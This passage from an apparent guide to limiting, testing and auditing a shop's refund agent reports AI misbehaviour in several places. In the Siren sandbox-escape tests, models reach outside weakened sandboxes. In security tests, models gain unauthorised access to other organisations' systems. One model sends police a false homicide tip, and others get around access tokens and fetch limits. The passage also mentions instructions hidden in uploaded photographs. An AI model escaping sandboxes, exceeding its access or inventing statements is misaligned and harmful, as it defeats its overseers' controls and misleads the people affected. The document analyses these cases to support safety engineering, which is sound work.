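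A guard deals with those cases. If the payment tool sends no more than $200 on any order, the month's loss falls from $51,980 to at most

99 × $20 + $200 = $2,180

with the same model making the same 100 mistakes. A tool that rejects an oversized payment outright, instead of paying the first $200, would save the last $200 too. The cap has to apply to the order and not just to each payment, since 250 payments of $200 also come to $50,000.

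A warning might be a message that appears on a clerk's screen when a refund looks unusual. It works only if the clerk reads it in time and acts on it. If the system flags one request in a hundred, the clerk sees 200 warnings a month, nearly all of them about harmless payments, and will probably start to click them away. Warnings are still useful for hazards that no rule can define, such as a customer whose story seems slightly inconsistent.

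### What a safety score can hide

The $50,000 payment barely affects the safety score that Rabanser and colleagues use, which is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its mean severity. Suppose each small overpayment has the lowest severity weight, 0.25, and the large payment has the highest, 1. The mean severity is then (99 × 0.25 + 1)/100, or 0.2575, and the score is

1 − 0.005 × 0.2575 = 0.9987

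If the large payment had been another $20 mistake, the loss would have been $2,000 instead of $51,980, but the score would have risen only from 0.99871 to 0.99875.

The weights are part of the problem, because they treat the large payment as four times as bad as a small one when it costs 2,500 times as much. But making the weights proportional to cost would not help. With $50,000 set to 1 and $20 to 0.0004, the score rises to 0.99995, because the small mistakes count for almost nothing and the large one is only one request in 20,000. A rare disaster barely changes any score that averages over all requests. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average for this reason, and a shop that can express its losses in money should report the total and the largest single loss instead.

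Their τ-bench results show the same difficulty. They checked whether agents changed bookings without permission, charged or refunded wrong amounts, skipped identity checks, or let customers persuade them to break the airline's policy. GPT-4o, another language model, read the full record of each run and judged the violations. The table combines figures from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *Claude 3.5 Haiku* and *GPT-5.2* pages.

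| Model | Released | Runs without a violation | Mean severity in the other runs | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 35.9% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 66.9% | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 94.9% | 0.63 | 0.97 |

GPT-5.2 broke the rules far less often than the older models, but its violations were about as severe. Its figures are consistent with four violations in 78 runs, and four violations can average a severity of 0.63 only if at least one had the highest severity. Four cases are too few for a firm comparison, but they show that 0.97 doesn't mean the remaining failures are minor.

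Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, which lists 13 agents, has a clearer example. The third-place agent has a safety score of 0.98, but its violations have a mean severity of 0.75, the worst on the list. Because the agent had so few violations, that average implies that half of them had the highest severity. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but the agents' means on this page range from 0.50, their weight for medium severity, to 0.75.

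The severity weights also depend on the cutoffs between severity levels. The judging model rates each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions class an exposure of personal data as high severity, from 6 to 8. The scoring then counts any rating from 5.5 to 8 as medium severity, with a weight of 0.5. A shop that regards any leak as a disaster would have to change this conversion. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model as judge raises its own reliability concerns.

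Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models, which is a bad sign for an agent whose main job is refunds. The scores are also too close together to help the shop choose a model. On Princeton's dashboard, which averages the two benchmarks, 14 of the 15 agents score at least 0.90 for safety. The shop would learn more from reading the records of the few runs that went badly.

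### Kinds of predefined limit

The $200 cap limits amounts. Other limits restrict where the shop uses the agent, what the agent may do, and when it must stop.

| Limit on | Rule for the refund agent | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Place of use | Messages in English about orders from the past 90 days | A filter that checks each request before the agent receives it |
| Actions | Open only the logged-in customer's orders; pay only to the original card | Permissions in the two tools |
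| Amounts | At most $200 an order, never more than the customer paid, and a daily total | The payment tool |
| Stopping and handing over | Stop after three failed lookups or a second claim on the same order | The program that runs the agent |

A limit on where a system may be used works only if something detects when the system is outside it. Al-Refai and colleagues write that vehicles must recognise when conditions no longer match their intended domain and then fall back to a safe behaviour. A car might slow down and pull over. The refund agent's fallback is much easier, because it can pass a message in French to the staff, so the shop has little reason to let it guess.

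Limits on actions should specify what the agent may do and block everything else. The list of permitted actions can be short, whereas a list of forbidden ones would have to anticipate every harmful action. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like that of an untrusted computer account.

Without a limit on the daily total, an agent stuck in a loop could pay out $200 a second on different orders, or $720,000 in an hour, while staying within the cap on each order. If normal refunds come to about $25,000 a day, a daily limit of $40,000 would stop the loop after a little over three minutes, even if it began before the day's first genuine refund. The same limit might stop genuine refunds on the busiest day in January, so someone must have the authority to raise it.

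Pan and colleagues recommend responding to an agent more strongly as the risk grows, from keeping a more detailed log to pausing, asking a person to confirm, blocking the action and finally isolating the system. Rabanser and colleagues note that a sensitive threshold for intervening annoys users with false alarms, while a lax one lets harmful actions through. They suggest considering whether an action can be reversed. A refund that the bank can recall could then go ahead under a looser rule.

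### Instructions and enforced limits

The shop could write the $200 cap into the agent's instructions or build it into the payment tool. An instruction is text that the model processes along with the customer's messages, the order record and any text in an uploaded photograph. The model may misread it, give it too little weight in a long conversation, or follow a contrary instruction that a fraudster has hidden in the photograph. A cap in the payment tool is a comparison between two numbers, which nothing in the conversation affects, provided the agent can't alter the tool. In Guide 51's ranking, an instruction to a model is closer to a warning than to a guard, because it works only if the model follows it.

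Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has measured how models behave when an enforced limit is faulty. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes tests in which a model does a routine task inside a deliberately weakened sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. In these tests, something outside the sandbox would help the model finish the task.

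杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports for the Chinese news site DoNews that Anthropic built 26 kinds of faulty sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. Each faulty sandbox sat inside a sound one so that nothing could reach real systems. The model might be told that its task was urgent, but it was never told or permitted to leave the sandbox. Anthropic distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable justification.

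The results depend heavily on whether one counts reaching outside or unjustified use. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. Their rate of unjustified use was much lower, at 0.6 to 1.6 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 per cent for the older Mythos 5. A headline such as Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) does not specify what counts as an escape. For the newer models, a reader who mistook the rate of unjustified use for the rate of reaching outside would underestimate the latter by a factor of at least 13.

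When Anthropic described the sandbox and its rules to the models, and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission, they reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96 per cent less often. For the newer models, the rate fell to about 2 per cent or less. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting faults in the sandbox and an automatic check on each command before it ran. With all three measures, unjustified use fell to 0.1 per cent for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models tested.

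The result of zero is less conclusive than it looks. Even if each model faced 1,700 independent scenarios, a result of zero would support only the conclusion that the true rate is below about 0.2 per cent, and these scenarios are not fully independent because they share 26 sandboxes. The models may also have recognised the tests. In 43 per cent of transcripts from a separate set of Anthropic's behavioural audits, reviewers linked internal signs of test awareness in Mythos 5.2 to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), objects that Anthropic gives little indication of the size of this effect, or even its direction. On the other hand, Siren is designed to tempt the models and runs them without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, so its rates are not estimates of what happens in ordinary use.

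Anthropic warns that these measures do not replace a properly configured sandbox. It makes sense for the shop to use both kinds of limit. The instruction keeps the agent from attempting most oversized payments, which saves time and avoids confusing customers, and the payment tool blocks the rest.

### Counting handovers

Every limit prevents the system from doing some legitimate work. If 3 per cent of honest requests exceed $200, the cap sends about 600 a month to the staff. At five minutes each, these requests take 50 hours of staff time a month, and the customers wait longer.

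The agent's reliability now depends on how the shop counts these requests. If the agent still makes its 100 mistakes and each handover also counts as a failure, reliability is

1 − 700/20,000 = 96.5 per cent

If a handover counts as correct behaviour, it is

1 − 100/20,000 = 99.5 per cent

The agent's behaviour is the same under both counts, but it misses its 99.5 per cent target on the first and just meets it on the second. The contract must therefore specify in advance which count applies.

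Pan and colleagues count a justified escalation as reliable behaviour. The agent isn't permitted to pay a request above the cap, and the shop intended it to hand such requests over, so doing so should count as correct. But the shop should publish the 3 per cent handover figure next to the 99.5 per cent reliability score, so that the high score doesn't obscure needless handovers.

The counting rule can also affect how engineers design the agent. If every handover counts against them, the easiest way to improve the figure is to loosen the rules on when the agent must hand over. Pan and colleagues cite experiments with groups of agents in which violations of authorisation increased as agents delegated work through more levels, even when the groups completed more tasks. A completion rate alone would have made those systems look better as they became less safe. Giving the agent an acceptable alternative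 to finishing the task, as Siren's fault-reporting tool does, may ease this conflict. The refund agent already has such an alternative because it can pass requests to staff, as long as nobody penalises it for doing so.

A stricter limit isn't always worth its cost. At $30 an hour, the 600 handovers cost $1,500 a month. The $200 cap saves $49,800 each time it stops a $50,000 payment, so on money alone it is worth having if such payments would otherwise happen more than once every 33 months. Suppose only 0.5 per cent of honest requests exceed $500. A $500 cap would then cost about $250 a month in staff time and raise the worst loss on an order by only $300. The higher cap looks better on these figures, although a fraudster who knows the limit could claim more. The owner can start at $200 and raise the cap once the staff have seen what kinds of claim fall between $200 and $500.

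### Guidance for machines and medical devices

Industries that build dangerous equipment have long separated the parts that do the work from the parts that keep people safe. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with the safety parts, such as the switch that keeps a lift from moving while its door is open. The ISO/IEC technical report *Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) applies this approach to AI. It covers AI used within a safety function, conventional safety functions for equipment that AI controls, and AI used to design safety functions.

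The report also sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can show that it is safe. The first class covers simple techniques for which existing functional safety standards are enough. In the second, engineers can identify the required properties and find additional methods to establish them. In the third, no known set of methods is enough. A large language model is hard to place in the first class, which is a good reason to keep it out of the safety function.

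The $200 cap does this. Its safety doesn't depend on the model, so the engineers can check it by trying to send $199.99, $200.01, a negative amount and a payment in another currency. Those few tests provide better evidence about oversized payments than 30,000 conversations with the agent. The comparison with machinery is limited because TR 5469 mainly concerns physical equipment and contains guidance, not requirements. ISO/IEC has been developing a successor series, TS 22440, intended to include requirements.

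Medical regulators have also dealt with the problem that an AI product can change after approval. A US manufacturer may normally need to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it significantly changes a device. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance on AI, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission as long as it follows the plan.

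For example, the manufacturer of software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. The plan would specify the images, the minimum accuracy, and what happens if the new version falls short. The manufacturer could not use the plan to add tumour diagnosis, because changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

The shop could write a similar plan for its supplier. The supplier could reword the prompt or move to a newer model if the new version failed on at most ten of 3,400 fresh requests. Otherwise, it would have to keep the old version running. The supplier would need the owner's approval to raise the cap, add a tool or extend the agent to another country. This plan is stricter than a promise to retest after changes, because it fixes the list of permitted changes before anyone has a new version to sell. It can't control changes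 the supplier doesn't know about, such as an unannounced update by the company that hosts the model.

### Hazards nobody foresaw

Limits written in advance can cover only the problems their writers thought of. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues argue that monitors that follow fixed rules can offer formal guarantees but cover few new kinds of failure. If this objection were decisive, a list of limits would mostly protect the shop against problems it already knew about.

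Limits on consequences are a better defence against surprises than limits on causes. A rule against misplaced decimal points stops one cause of large payments, whereas the $200 cap applies to the payment itself and so stops large payments whatever their cause, including causes nobody has imagined. Similarly, if a tool can open only the logged-in customer's records, the shop doesn't have to foresee how an agent might be led to open someone else's. It only has to foresee that this would be harmful.

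This reply works less well for small losses that add up. Refunds for parcels that the courier later delivers never exceed the cap, and normal variation in the daily total may hide them. Pan and colleagues recommend monitoring for sequences of actions that look ordinary one by one but don't fit the authorised task. But each sequence here looks like a normal refund, so someone has to compare refunds with deliveries to find the problem. The shop will do that only after it has thought of the hazard or lost money to it.

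A limit can also be missing when everyone believes it is in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a set that contained the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. The shop should therefore test the limit itself by trying to send $201 through the live payment tool after every update.

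No list of hazards will be complete, so the final statement of remaining risk should cover unmeasured risks as well as those the shop has measured. For the furniture plan, the owner might accept about $2,000 a month in small overpayments, a loss of up to $200 on any one order, and 600 customers who have to wait for a clerk. The statement should add that the rate of data leaks is unknown and that nobody has yet compared refunds with deliveries. The owner can then decide whether to launch now or wait for that comparison.

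## Keeping an audit trail

The shop needs records of both refunds and deliveries so that it can match them and find out how often it refunds parcels that the courier later delivers. It also needs records to answer a complaint that arrives months after a decision, and to show an auditor which person approved the rule behind that decision. An audit trail serves all these purposes as long as somebody reads it and readers can detect later changes to it.

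### The flight recorder as a model

In the early 1950s, investigators struggled to explain the crashes of several Comets, the first jet airliners. David Warren, a scientist at Australia's Aeronautical Research Laboratories, proposed a crash-proof recorder in *A Device for Assisting Investigation into Aircraft Accidents* (1954). His prototype stored four hours of cockpit speech and instrument readings. Shneiderman models AI audit trails on flight recorders.

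A flight recorder runs all the time, so it captures the minutes before anyone knew there was a problem. An agent's log should also run all the time, because a log that starts when an error occurs leaves out whatever led to the error. Recorders can also lose evidence by running too long. A panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, and the jet's cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of audio. Nobody switched it off in time after the landing, so it recorded over the audio of the accident.

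An agent's log is easier to tamper with than an airliner's flight recorder. The recorder sits in a sealed, armoured box, while the log is usually a file on a server, and the person under investigation may be the one who administers that server.

### What to record

Ojewale illustrates the problem with an invented bank whose AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's investigators need to know which model, prompt and settings were live that day and who had approved them. In many companies these facts are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. Ojewale's remedy is a single trail that begins with the choice of model. For the refund agent, it might contain the following:

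| Stage | What the shop records | What this can establish later |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Model name and version; source and version of any data used to adapt it | Whether the agent relied on outdated or forbidden data |
| Testing | Versions tested, test requests, results and known gaps | What the shop knew before launch |
| Approval | Who approved the launch, for which orders and amounts; any waivers | Who accepted which risk |
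| Launch and changes | Prompt, policy, tools and limits, each with a start time | Which configuration handled a given request |
| Use | Inputs, tool calls, permission checks, staff interventions, outcomes | What happened to one customer |
| Follow-up | Complaints, corrections, incidents and repairs | Whether the decision was right |

A waiver is permission to depart from a standard control, such as a required test, for a limited time or purpose. Ojewale gives waivers and approvals their own entries, along with attestations, which are formal statements such as "we have the right to use these data". These entries are in the same trail as the technical events, so a reader can see whether a manager approved a new prompt two days after it went live.

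The shop can decide which details to store by going through its rules. One rule is that the agent must look up an order before paying. If the log records payments but not lookups, nobody can tell from it whether the agent followed the rule. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a detail the record omits, the record can't show whether the system complied.

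They also recommend recording failed and blocked attempts. In their example, an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites it and obtains a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the check.

Checking each of the three criteria requires different entries in the audit trail. Reliability is measured from the number of failures and the total number of requests, so the trail has to include requests that went well. Checking safety requires records of breaches and near misses. If the payment tool normally rejects five attempts a week to pay more than $200, and one week it rejects 30, the shop has lost nothing but should find out why. A log of completed payments would leave out all 30. Checking trustworthiness requires a record of decisions and who made them,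 so that an outsider can see who accepted a known risk, when, and on what evidence.

The agent can't be relied on to flag its own mistakes, so when a complaint is justified, staff have to link it to the original decision. They should do this in a new entry, because editing the old one would destroy the evidence of what the agent did.

### One disputed refund

Suppose that on 12 November a customer asks for a $180 refund on a table with a cracked leg. The agent refuses because the 30-day refund period is over. The customer replies that the table arrived only 23 days ago.

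The entry below uses the eight fields proposed in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for recording what AI agents do. A last row holds the links that protect the entry against tampering.

| Field | Entry 48,210, 12 November, 10:42:07 |
|---|---|
| Intent | Refuse request 31,877 because the refund period is over |
| Policy evaluation | Refund policy version 7: 34 days since dispatch, limit 30; refusal permitted |
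| Human approval | Not required |
| Execution | Send refusal and close request |
| Effects | Message delivered; no payment |
| Context | Order dispatched 9 October, delivered 20 October; customer's photograph; live system |
| Code | Agent version 4, prompt version 12 |
| Delegation | None; the customer wrote directly |
| Links | Fingerprints of entry 48,209 and of this entry |

The customer and the agent both had the correct delivery date, but version 7 of the policy counts the 30 days from dispatch. A clerk searches back through the trail and finds that version 6 counted them from delivery. Version 7 went live on 3 November with the approval of the operations manager, who also signed a waiver to skip the full retest that a new policy requires, on the grounds that only the wording had changed.

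The agent therefore followed its policy, the policy was wrong, and the shop had skipped a test that might have exposed the error. The shop owes the customer $180. The clerk can also search for every refusal since 3 November in which the agent gave the same reason for an order delivered within the previous 30 days. If there are 14 more, the shop can pay those customers before they complain.

As Ojewale points out, an audit trail shows the order of events but not their causes. The policy changed before the refusal, but something else might have changed as well. To check, the shop can run the request several times under each version of the policy, keeping everything else the same. It can do this only because the entry identifies the agent, the prompt and the data.

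Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of the entry because its form varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and some providers may forbid customers to log it. Such reasoning may also be untrue, which is a separate problem.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash function turns any piece of data into a fingerprint of fixed length. The same data always give the same fingerprint, and even a changed comma gives a different one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint F of each entry depends on the entry's content and on the previous fingerprint:

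F(n) = H(content of entry n, F(n − 1))

Here H is the hash function. To show how the chain works, we can replace H with a simple rule that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the refund in dollars, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so we use 0 as its previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Refund | Fingerprint | Recalculated after changing entry 3 to $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
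| 1 | $40 | 040 | 040 |
| 2 | $25 | 305 | 305 |
| 3 | $180 | 315 | 215 |
| 4 | $60 | 265 | 565 |
| 5 | $15 | 870 | 970 |

For entry 3, the calculation is 7 × 305 + 180 = 2,315, which gives the fingerprint 315. Suppose a dishonest employee changes the refund to $80. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 215, but the log still contains 315. If the employee replaces 315 with 215, entry 4 no longer fits, because its fingerprint should now be 565. To remove every mismatch, the employee must replace all the later fingerprints, and the chain then ends in 970 instead of 870.

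The simple rule is easy to cheat, since a refund of $1,180 would also have given entry 3 the fingerprint 315. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible fingerprints. Nobody knows a practical way to find different content with the same fingerprint.

### What the chain misses

A computer can replace all the later fingerprints in moments. Without an outside copy of the last fingerprint, the employee could rewrite everything from entry 3 onwards, or delete entries 4 and 5, and the resulting log would pass every check. The chain therefore protects the log only if somebody out of the employee's reach knows that it should end in 870. The shop could email the latest fingerprint to its accountant every night. Ojewale writes that recalculating the chain confirms that nobody has cut it short, but this is true only if the auditor knows where it should end.

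Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this weakness on a log of 10,000 simulated events. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the end. A plain hash chain detected the change at nine positions and missed it at the last entry. The 90 per cent detection rate depends on their choice of positions, because a random edit would almost never hit the last entry, while an intruder who understood the chain would aim for it.

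A nightly email still leaves the entries made since the last one exposed. At 20,000 requests a month, those entries cover up to about 670 requests. An hourly email would reduce that to about 28.

A company could also keep two versions of its log and show one to a customer and the other to an auditor. Each version would be internally consistent, so the customer and auditor could detect the fraud only if they both compared their fingerprints with the same outside copy. *Agent Flight Recorder* provides this copy by posting fingerprints on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. With the fingerprints posted there, the system detected a second version at all ten positions tested.

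To reduce the number of postings, the recorder groups events in hundreds. It combines each group's fingerprints in pairs, then does the same with the results until one fingerprint represents the whole group. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that an entry belongs to a group, the shop supplies seven other fingerprints instead of the other 99 entries.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that posting 100,000 events this way would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. At five events per request, the shop generates 100,000 events a month. They consider a public blockchain worthwhile only if the parties have not already agreed on an intermediary they trust. If the shop's customers and auditors accept its accountant as that intermediary, the email is enough.

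A hash chain cannot reveal that an entry was never written. If a clerk sends a refund through the bank's website, for example, the agent's log will not contain it. The shop can find the missing entry by comparing the log with its bank statement, which comes from a different organisation. It should compare both the number of payments and their total value every month.

The chain does not detect entries that were false when they were written. If the courier wrongly marks a parcel as returned, the log preserves the mistake. An intruder who takes over the server can also add false entries with valid fingerprints. The chain protects only entries that an outside fingerprint already covered before the break-in.

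### What recording costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds to record an event with every protection, compared with 20 for plain logging. The protections also increased each event's size from 272 to 512 bytes. At that size, the shop's 100,000 events a month would need about 51 megabytes, plus space for customers' photographs. Most of these measurements used simulated events, but a replay of 38 real actions by a coding agent showed a similar pattern.

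They also tested how easily investigators could find evidence. In one simulated attack, a text search for the relevant safety check returned 79 matches, only one of which was right. A search by field returned only that match. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the searches themselves, so investigators facing an unfamiliar incident would probably do worse. But the test shows why the sample entry has separate fields instead of a paragraph of text.

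*Auditable Agents* reports results for a different tool, Aegis, which checks each action before the agent can carry it out and then adds a signed entry to a hash chain. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call. For a refund request with three tool calls, the delay would total about 25 milliseconds, which no customer would notice.

Mistaken interventions are likely to harm the shop more than the delay does. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, but it wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 720 of the shop's 60,000 monthly calls. A shop that only wanted records could log every call without blocking any, but it would lose the protection.

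Nian and colleagues also cite a scan that reported 617 security findings, 44 per cent of them critical, in six well-known open-source agent projects. Nearly two-thirds of the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. Nian and colleagues infer that the projects are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The scan looked for security flaws and did not measure whether anyone could reconstruct what the agents had done. The inference is plausible, because an attacker who can run commands through a tool may also be able to alter the log, but a project with many flaws might still keep good records on a separate server.

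When records are missing, investigators can sometimes recover some of the information. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. After the researchers removed all the agents' names and identifiers, it identified agents correctly only 21 to 24 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent at most for other methods.

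The method has to be in place before the text is written, and it can't show whether a payment followed the rules. A shop with one agent and no log would learn more from its bank statement and the customer's copy of the conversation.

Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. The Air Canada case is a counterexample if accountability includes legal responsibility, because the tribunal held the airline responsible without any records of how its chatbot worked. By not producing records, the airline lost the chance to defend itself. The claim holds better if accountability means finding causes, since the customer's screenshot could not show why the chatbot gave the wrong answer.

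### Records that nobody reads

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. During an automated test, the model was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out, and one page had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

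Anthropic could reconstruct all this from its records, which included the model's message and the instructions it had been given. Those instructions forbade the model to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. From this evidence, Anthropic judged that the model was probably just producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, but said its view might change.

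Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It told the police on 7 October according to the police, or 8 October according to Anthropic. So about nine-tenths of the delay, which the police called "unacceptable", came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police also had a record of the message, which they found in the website's files after Anthropic contacted them. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

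The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. In others, Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around access tokens or fees to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

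An earlier search shows how large the problem of reading the records can be. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had begun reviewing its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. That review missed one of the four cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic found the missing transcripts only in August, while gathering material to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

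In the wider search that followed, an automatic scan of 481 million transcripts picked out the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude's review, which was more expensive than the scan, then covered only those transcripts, about 2 per cent of the total.

The shop could use the same two stages. Each night, a short program could check every entry for payments without a lookup, two payments on one order, and refusals within 30 days of delivery. If it flagged 2 per cent of requests, staff would have 400 a month to read, which would take about 33 hours at five minutes each. The check on refusals would have caught the faulty refund policy on the first night it led to a wrong refusal.

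However, a program finds only what it was written to detect. A check for forbidden actions would probably have missed the police tip, because the instructions allowed the model to submit forms. The staff therefore still need to check randomly chosen decisions each week.

Reading the audit trail faster is useful, but a false tip has already gone out by the time anyone reads about it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Bot Mutiny reports that newer tools blocked all the cases in the October review in Anthropic's tests. Success on known cases is weak evidence that the tools will block new ones. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring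 works.

### Legal duties and how long to keep records

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires providers, which are usually the developers, to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organisations that use the systems. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

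Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. These include the times of use and the people who verified each match. The article doesn't require a hash chain for any system, so a company could comply with a log that its administrators can edit without leaving a trace. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but a shop that copied only the Act's wording into a contract could not be sure of getting an audit trail.

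These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

Technical standards could specify the log contents that the Act leaves open. In 2025, ISO/IEC circulated a draft standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Bindschaedler and colleagues also mention an Internet Engineering Task Force draft for a hash-chained log format for agents.

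Six months may be too short for disputes about money. Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot in November 2022, and the tribunal ruled in 2024. An airline that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the conversation before the ruling. The shop should keep entries about a refund until the customer can no longer bring a claim, and suspend deletion as soon as a dispute begins.

### Privacy

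To protect people's privacy, Ojewale recommends logging facts about an event rather than its full text, and removing personal details where possible. In the disputed refund, the clerk needed the dates, the policy version and the decision, but not the customer's name or address.

Sometimes the shop needs the original message or photograph. If it stored these in the hash chain, deleting one at a customer's request would break every later link. *Agent Flight Recorder* keeps them in separate encrypted files and puts only their fingerprints in the chain. The shop can then give an auditor the key to one disputed request without revealing the rest.

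The shop can also make a file unreadable by destroying its key, and the chain will still pass every check. But destroying the key for a single entry is not enough in this design, because anyone who holds the key for its group can recalculate the entry's key. Whether destroying the keys counts as deletion under EU data protection law depends partly on whether the remaining details could still identify the customer.

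Fingerprints can also reveal information. If customers have six-digit numbers, a laptop can calculate the fingerprints of all million possible numbers within seconds and look for a match. The usual protection is to add a long random value to the data before calculating the fingerprint, and to store that value with the encrypted file.

The trail also records what the staff do, including how long each clerk spends on a request. Ojewale warns against using logs as an excuse to monitor workers, and recommends recording who looks at the logs. If a manager used the trail to rank clerks by speed, the clerks would have a reason to approve unusual refunds without checking them.

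## Explaining the system's behaviour and checking the explanation

A hash chain protects whatever the log contains, including a false reason for refusing a refund. A customer can usually tell whether an explanation answers the question, but it takes a test to find out whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what really produced the output.

### One refusal, several questions

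Suppose a customer asks a shop for a $120 refund because a mirror arrived cracked. A language model reads the customer's message and photograph and records a few facts. Ordinary code then converts those facts into points and refuses any damage claim that scores below 4.

| Fact | Points available | This claim |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph shows damage to the goods | 3 | 3 |
| The photograph shows damage to the packaging | 2 | 0 |
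| The customer reported the damage within two days | 1 | 0 |
| Each earlier damage claim this year | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | 2 |

The customer, the clerk who handles the appeal and the shop's auditor may each want a different kind of explanation for this refusal.

| Question | Kind of explanation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which limit applied? | The rule that fired | Damage claims below 4 points get no refund |
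| Why did this claim fall short? | The weight of each input | 3 points for the cracked mirror, less 1 for an earlier claim |
| What would have changed the result? | The smallest change that reverses it | Visible damage to the packaging, which adds 2 points |
| Why did the agent record no damage to the packaging? | The model's written reasoning | The carton behind the mirror looks intact |
| Who decided? | The log entry | Agent version 4, using points that the operations manager approved; no clerk saw the claim |

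The rule and the weights are exact because the code uses them to make the decision. If the language model decided the whole claim, there would be no list of weights to read. Engineers could estimate each input's weight by changing one input at a time and rerunning the claim, or by fitting a simpler model to thousands of past decisions.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining a model with a simpler one. She points out that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. One that agrees with it 90 per cent of the time is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and nobody knows in advance which cases those are. An explanation can also give the same predictions as the original but use different factors. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a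 simple model to COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

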